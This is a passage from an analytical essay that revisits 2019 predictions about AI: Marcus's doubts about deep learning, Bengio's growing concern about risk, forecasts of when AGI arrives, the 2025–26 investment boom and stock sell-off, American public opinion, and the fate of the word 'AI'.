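Whether he was right depends on what he meant by "current techniques" when he spoke to the BBC. If he meant building larger versions of the 2019 networks that learned only by predicting text, he was right that something else would be needed, though that approach still had room for much more progress than "only so far" suggests. Brown and colleagues also wrote in the GPT-3 paper that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and they suggested learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning, and images as possible additions. Developers later used all three.

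But those additions are deep learning too. If "current techniques" meant deep learning as a family, Marcus's claim looks wrong so far. Reinforcement learning changes what a neural network learns from, but the system is still a neural network. Code interpreters already existed in 2019, but GPT-2 could rarely have written a useful program for one to run, so improvements in the networks must explain a good part of the gain. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI said its model used no tools, so it is hard to credit the result to a harness.

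There is some evidence that symbolic methods can add to what neural networks achieve. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning. The program solved 13.33% of a public set at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the pair did better than either alone. These results cover one kind of puzzle, under contest limits on hardware, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

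Developers also built something rather different from what Marcus proposed in February 2020. He wanted systems with explicit knowledge and detailed internal models of the world, and a language model that calls a Python interpreter has neither unless it writes them itself. He seems to agree that the job is unfinished, since his *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* still calls for "neurosymbolic AI and world models and causality". If any model that runs code counts as neurosymbolic, his prediction is much easier to satisfy than it was in 2020.

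### Bengio's change of emphasis and the dates for AGI

Yoshua Bengio's public concern shifted from exaggerated claims about AI to its dangers. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which researchers had thought to be decades or even centuries away, might come within a few years or decades. He had clearly changed his mind about how fast AI would advance, but this didn't contradict what he had told the BBC, because companies can oversell their systems in one decade and still build dangerous ones in the next.

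Forecasters still disagree widely about the timing. The 2019 survey gave even odds that machines would outdo people at most paid tasks by 2060. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. That milestone is narrower than the survey's, so the gap between 2060 and 2027 overstates how far opinion has moved.

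The group moved its forecast earlier very quickly. One member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had until recently given only a 50% chance of reaching the milestone before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and a guess that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The low end of that range leaves much less acceleration to extrapolate, and Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a reason to take it seriously.

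## Whether enthusiasm, money and public trust cooled

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes a consistent series on worldwide investment in AI companies going back to 2013. The series combines takeovers, minority stakes, public share offerings, and private investment such as venture capital.

| Year | All corporate investment in AI | Private investment alone |
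|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $103 billion | $58 billion |
| 2020 | $222 billion | $74 billion |
| 2021 | $361 billion | $145 billion |
| 2022 | $253 billion | $113 billion |
| 2023 | $201 billion | $104 billion |
| 2024 | $253 billion | $151 billion |
| 2025 | $582 billion | $345 billion |

Total AI investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023. Takeovers fell from $175 billion to $82 billion, which accounts for more than half of the drop, while private investment fell by only 28%. A takeover mostly pays a company's old shareholders, so private investment is probably the better guide to what companies could spend on research. Even at its low point in 2023, private investment was about 80% above its 2019 level.

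The 2022 survey of NLP researchers defined a winter as a fall of at least half in both funding and jobs. Funding fell by almost that much. The ordinary definition also requires interest in AI to fall, and the period was much further from meeting it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of the funding dip. By Shead's own definition, which is based only on hype, 2023 looks more like an AI summer. Investors were also retreating from technology companies of every kind during the dip, as central banks raised interest rates.

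Private investment then more than doubled in 2025, and nearly half of it went to companies working on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. American companies received 83% of the money, and most of it came from a small number of deals, 28 of them worth over $1 billion. The boom therefore depended on a few sponsors, much as the AI laboratories of the 1970s had, though on a far larger scale.

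The series excludes the huge sums that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spend on their own data centres. The sales of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, give some idea of the scale. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier and more than all corporate investment in AI in 2019. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, an analysis for Newsweek, cites forecasts that capital spending by America's biggest technology companies could total about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

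### How the sell-off unfolded

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, reached a record on 6 October 2026, up 18.7% on the year, but some investors were already selling. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* dates the start of the sell-off to early October, when several companies that build or run data centres delayed or cancelled plans to sell shares to the public. Investors first moved their money into chipmakers, which seemed safer, then into cloud companies such as Amazon and Alphabet, and eventually sold those as well. Prices for tokens, the units AI companies use to bill for their models' work, had also dropped considerably, which suggested to some investors that customers would not buy unlimited amounts at any price.

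American voters then backed limits on new data centres in the midterm elections at the start of November. Shares rose at first, but on 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The chipmaker AMD lost 17.3% in a day.

Higher interest rates made AI share prices harder to justify. Those prices depend heavily on profits expected many years from now, which are worth less today when safe bonds pay more. At 4% a year, $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 now, and at 5% about $61. Ten-year US government bonds were yielding close to 5% in late November, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates.

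The boom had also come to rely on debt. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending. It turned negative in 2026 at most of the giant American cloud companies, according to Croucher's summary of Puga's *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (2026), an analysis for the European Central Bank (ECB). These companies increasingly borrowed to fill the gap. The ECB also counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that don't appear on the big technology companies' books, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026).

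Some of the funding was circular, because Nvidia invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres. When such a customer buys Nvidia's chips, the sale counts as revenue, even though Nvidia supplied or guaranteed part of the money. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that such financing makes real demand hard to gauge. It also means trouble at Nvidia can spread quickly to the companies it supports.

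In *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, Bomey (2026) recounts that in November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a personal scandal, and Reuters reported that US regulators were examining the company's accounting. Nvidia's shares lost about 23% in the week to 20 November.

Anthropic went public on Thursday of that week at $83 a share, in the largest initial public offering ever. The shares reached $115.10 that day but closed below $90 on Friday. The Nasdaq fell 5.3% on Friday and 10% over the week, which left it 18% below its record and wiped out its gains for 2026. KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year*, a CNN report, adds that the VIX, which measures the turbulence investors expect, doubled within a week.

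Weak results don't explain the slide. Nvidia had just reported its enormous quarter and raised its revenue outlook for 2027, and the ECB found that the cloud companies' earnings had broadly kept pace with expectations. Brad Conger, chief investment officer of Hirtle & Co., told Institutional Investor that no single event had caused it and that expectations had been "just too high".

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, and Wall Street went on to have its best week in more than a year, according to Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). The rally recovered only part of the losses. The Nasdaq was still on course for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

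AI shares fell again on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter. Nvidia lost 7.8% that day, and the software and cloud company Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. The Nasdaq closed about 12% below its October record. By then it had regained nearly a third of what it had lost at its lowest point, and it was up about 4% on the year.

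### Whether the bubble has burst

Gary Marcus thinks enthusiasm, money and public trust have cooled. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), a post of 13 November, he restates a financial argument he first made in August 2023. He argues that AI companies use very similar techniques and training data, so none of them can keep a lead for long. They end up competing on price while the cost of training keeps rising, and the profits don't come. He also thinks the models are too unreliable for many business customers to earn back what they spend on them.

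In *Game over, man* (2026), published three days later, he argued that Nvidia's sales could not keep growing if the companies buying its chips made no profit from them. He also expected that Nvidia, under its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, would stop acting as the boom's "bank". Huang's return a week later weakened that second point, but Nvidia now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about supporting other companies.

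Marcus's warning about price competition has held up well, given how falling token prices unsettled investors, but his timing has not. He admits that inflated valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected, and annual investment in AI almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. Because the warning gave no date, it is hard to prove wrong. He also wrote that Anthropic would not find it easy to sell its shares in what looked like a crash. Anthropic's offering still set a record, though the shares briefly fell below their initial price the following week.

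Croucher sees the sell-off as investors' judgment of how companies finance AI, and thinks the technology "can thrive even as many of the companies financing it falter". He compares it to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more network capacity than anyone needed. Many of them went bankrupt, but demand eventually grew to use the networks.

One weakness of the comparison is that fibre-optic cable stays useful for decades, while AI chips age much faster. If demand took ten years to catch up, most of today's chips would be obsolete. There is some evidence that the industry has not yet built too much. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of the Wyoming Retirement System, told Institutional Investor that rental prices were rising "for even old GPU chips".

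Marcus and Croucher disagree less than their headlines suggest. Most of Marcus's argument is about who makes a profit, and an industry can lose money on a product that people use every day. The more important disagreement is over whether customers get enough out of AI to pay what it costs. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports a similar doubt among investors, who wonder whether the technology can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending. OpenAI's flat revenue is better evidence for Marcus than any share price, because revenue depends on customers and not on lenders. But the figure covers one company over two months, and some of its customers may have moved to a rival.

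### What falling share prices mean for research

A lower share price makes it harder or more expensive for a company to raise money, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. By late November investors had largely stopped buying new shares in the smaller companies that rent out AI chips, and even Meta was paying more to borrow. A laboratory that loses money has to keep raising more, so a long slump would probably lead to cuts in its research budget eventually. Two months is too short to tell whether that will happen. In the 1980s, the wider decline came years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed.

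Share prices also reflect everything a company does, not just its research. Nvidia's share price could fall because investors expect fewer data centres to run chatbots, or because of a scandal, without any experiment having to stop.

Steve Hanson's warning sign, a loss of government funding, now matters much less for the industry's largest laboratories. According to Stanford HAI, the US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, while private investors put fourteen times as much into American AI companies in 2025 alone. University groups may still depend heavily on public grants. If private investors withdrew, public funding near its past level could not replace their money.

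### Whether the public came to distrust AI

The anonymous researcher's claim that the public saw AI as "sinister" exaggerated how Americans felt at the time. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* and found that 41% supported the development of AI and 22% opposed it.

Public opinion soured later. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% gave that answer and only 8% said "too slowly". A month later, Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, and all five showed that result.

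These polls used different questions, so they don't form a single trend, and they cover only the United States. Still, the remark was a good forecast that American opinion would turn more negative. "Sinister" is too strong a word for most of what the polls measured, since a person can want AI to slow down without thinking it sinister.

The public also seems to have soured on AI for a different reason than in the usual story of an AI winter, in which people lose faith because the technology doesn't work. Most of the change in Pew's figures came between 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT showed the public what AI could do. The timing doesn't prove why opinion changed, but it fits worry about AI's abilities better than disappointment with them.

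Some of the anger has little to do with AI itself. Croucher cites research finding that data centres push up electricity prices, more for households than for businesses. Adam Choppin of the investment firm Xponance thinks voters were frustrated about the economy in general, and calls data centres "a politically neutral scapegoat". Whatever its cause, public distrust contributed to the fall in share prices through the votes against data centres.

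Meanwhile, people kept using AI. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88% of surveyed organisations used some kind of AI in 2025. The same report ranks the United States only 24th in the world for adoption, at 28.3%. The 53% and 28.3% figures probably use different definitions of a user, but by either definition tens of millions of Americans use a technology that most Americans want to slow down. Stanford HAI also estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers beyond what they paid for it, and most of the tools cost them little or nothing. Habit and low prices may explain more of the use than trust does.

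### What became of the word "AI"

Samim Winiger's forecast that people would stop lumping things together as "AI" fits a familiar pattern. Computer scientists call it the AI effect, in which people stop thinking of a task as requiring intelligence once a machine does it reliably. Route planners came out of AI research, for example, but hardly anyone now calls the one in a phone an AI.

Large language models have so far kept the label "AI". More specific terms such as "chatbot" and "agent" spread, but mostly as names for kinds of AI, not as replacements for the word. On the stock market, the label stretched to cover companies outside the software industry. The "AI stocks" that fell on 5 November included GE Vernova, which sells power equipment, and those that recovered later in the month included Sandisk, which makes data storage.

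The US government went further in the opposite direction from Winiger's forecast. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition stayed the same, so the new name covers everything the old one did. The same name can now refer to a fairly modest program in a government office and to the machines in Nick Bostrom's book. The AI effect may still apply to language models, since it took years to apply to chess, but the order won't speed it up.

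In the autumn of 2026 investors began to demand evidence that the spending would pay off, which brought them some way towards the more measured view that Catherine Breslin had hoped for. It is still hard to call their behaviour measured, because the Nasdaq fell by a tenth in one week and Wall Street had its best week in over a year the next, although very little about the technology had changed.
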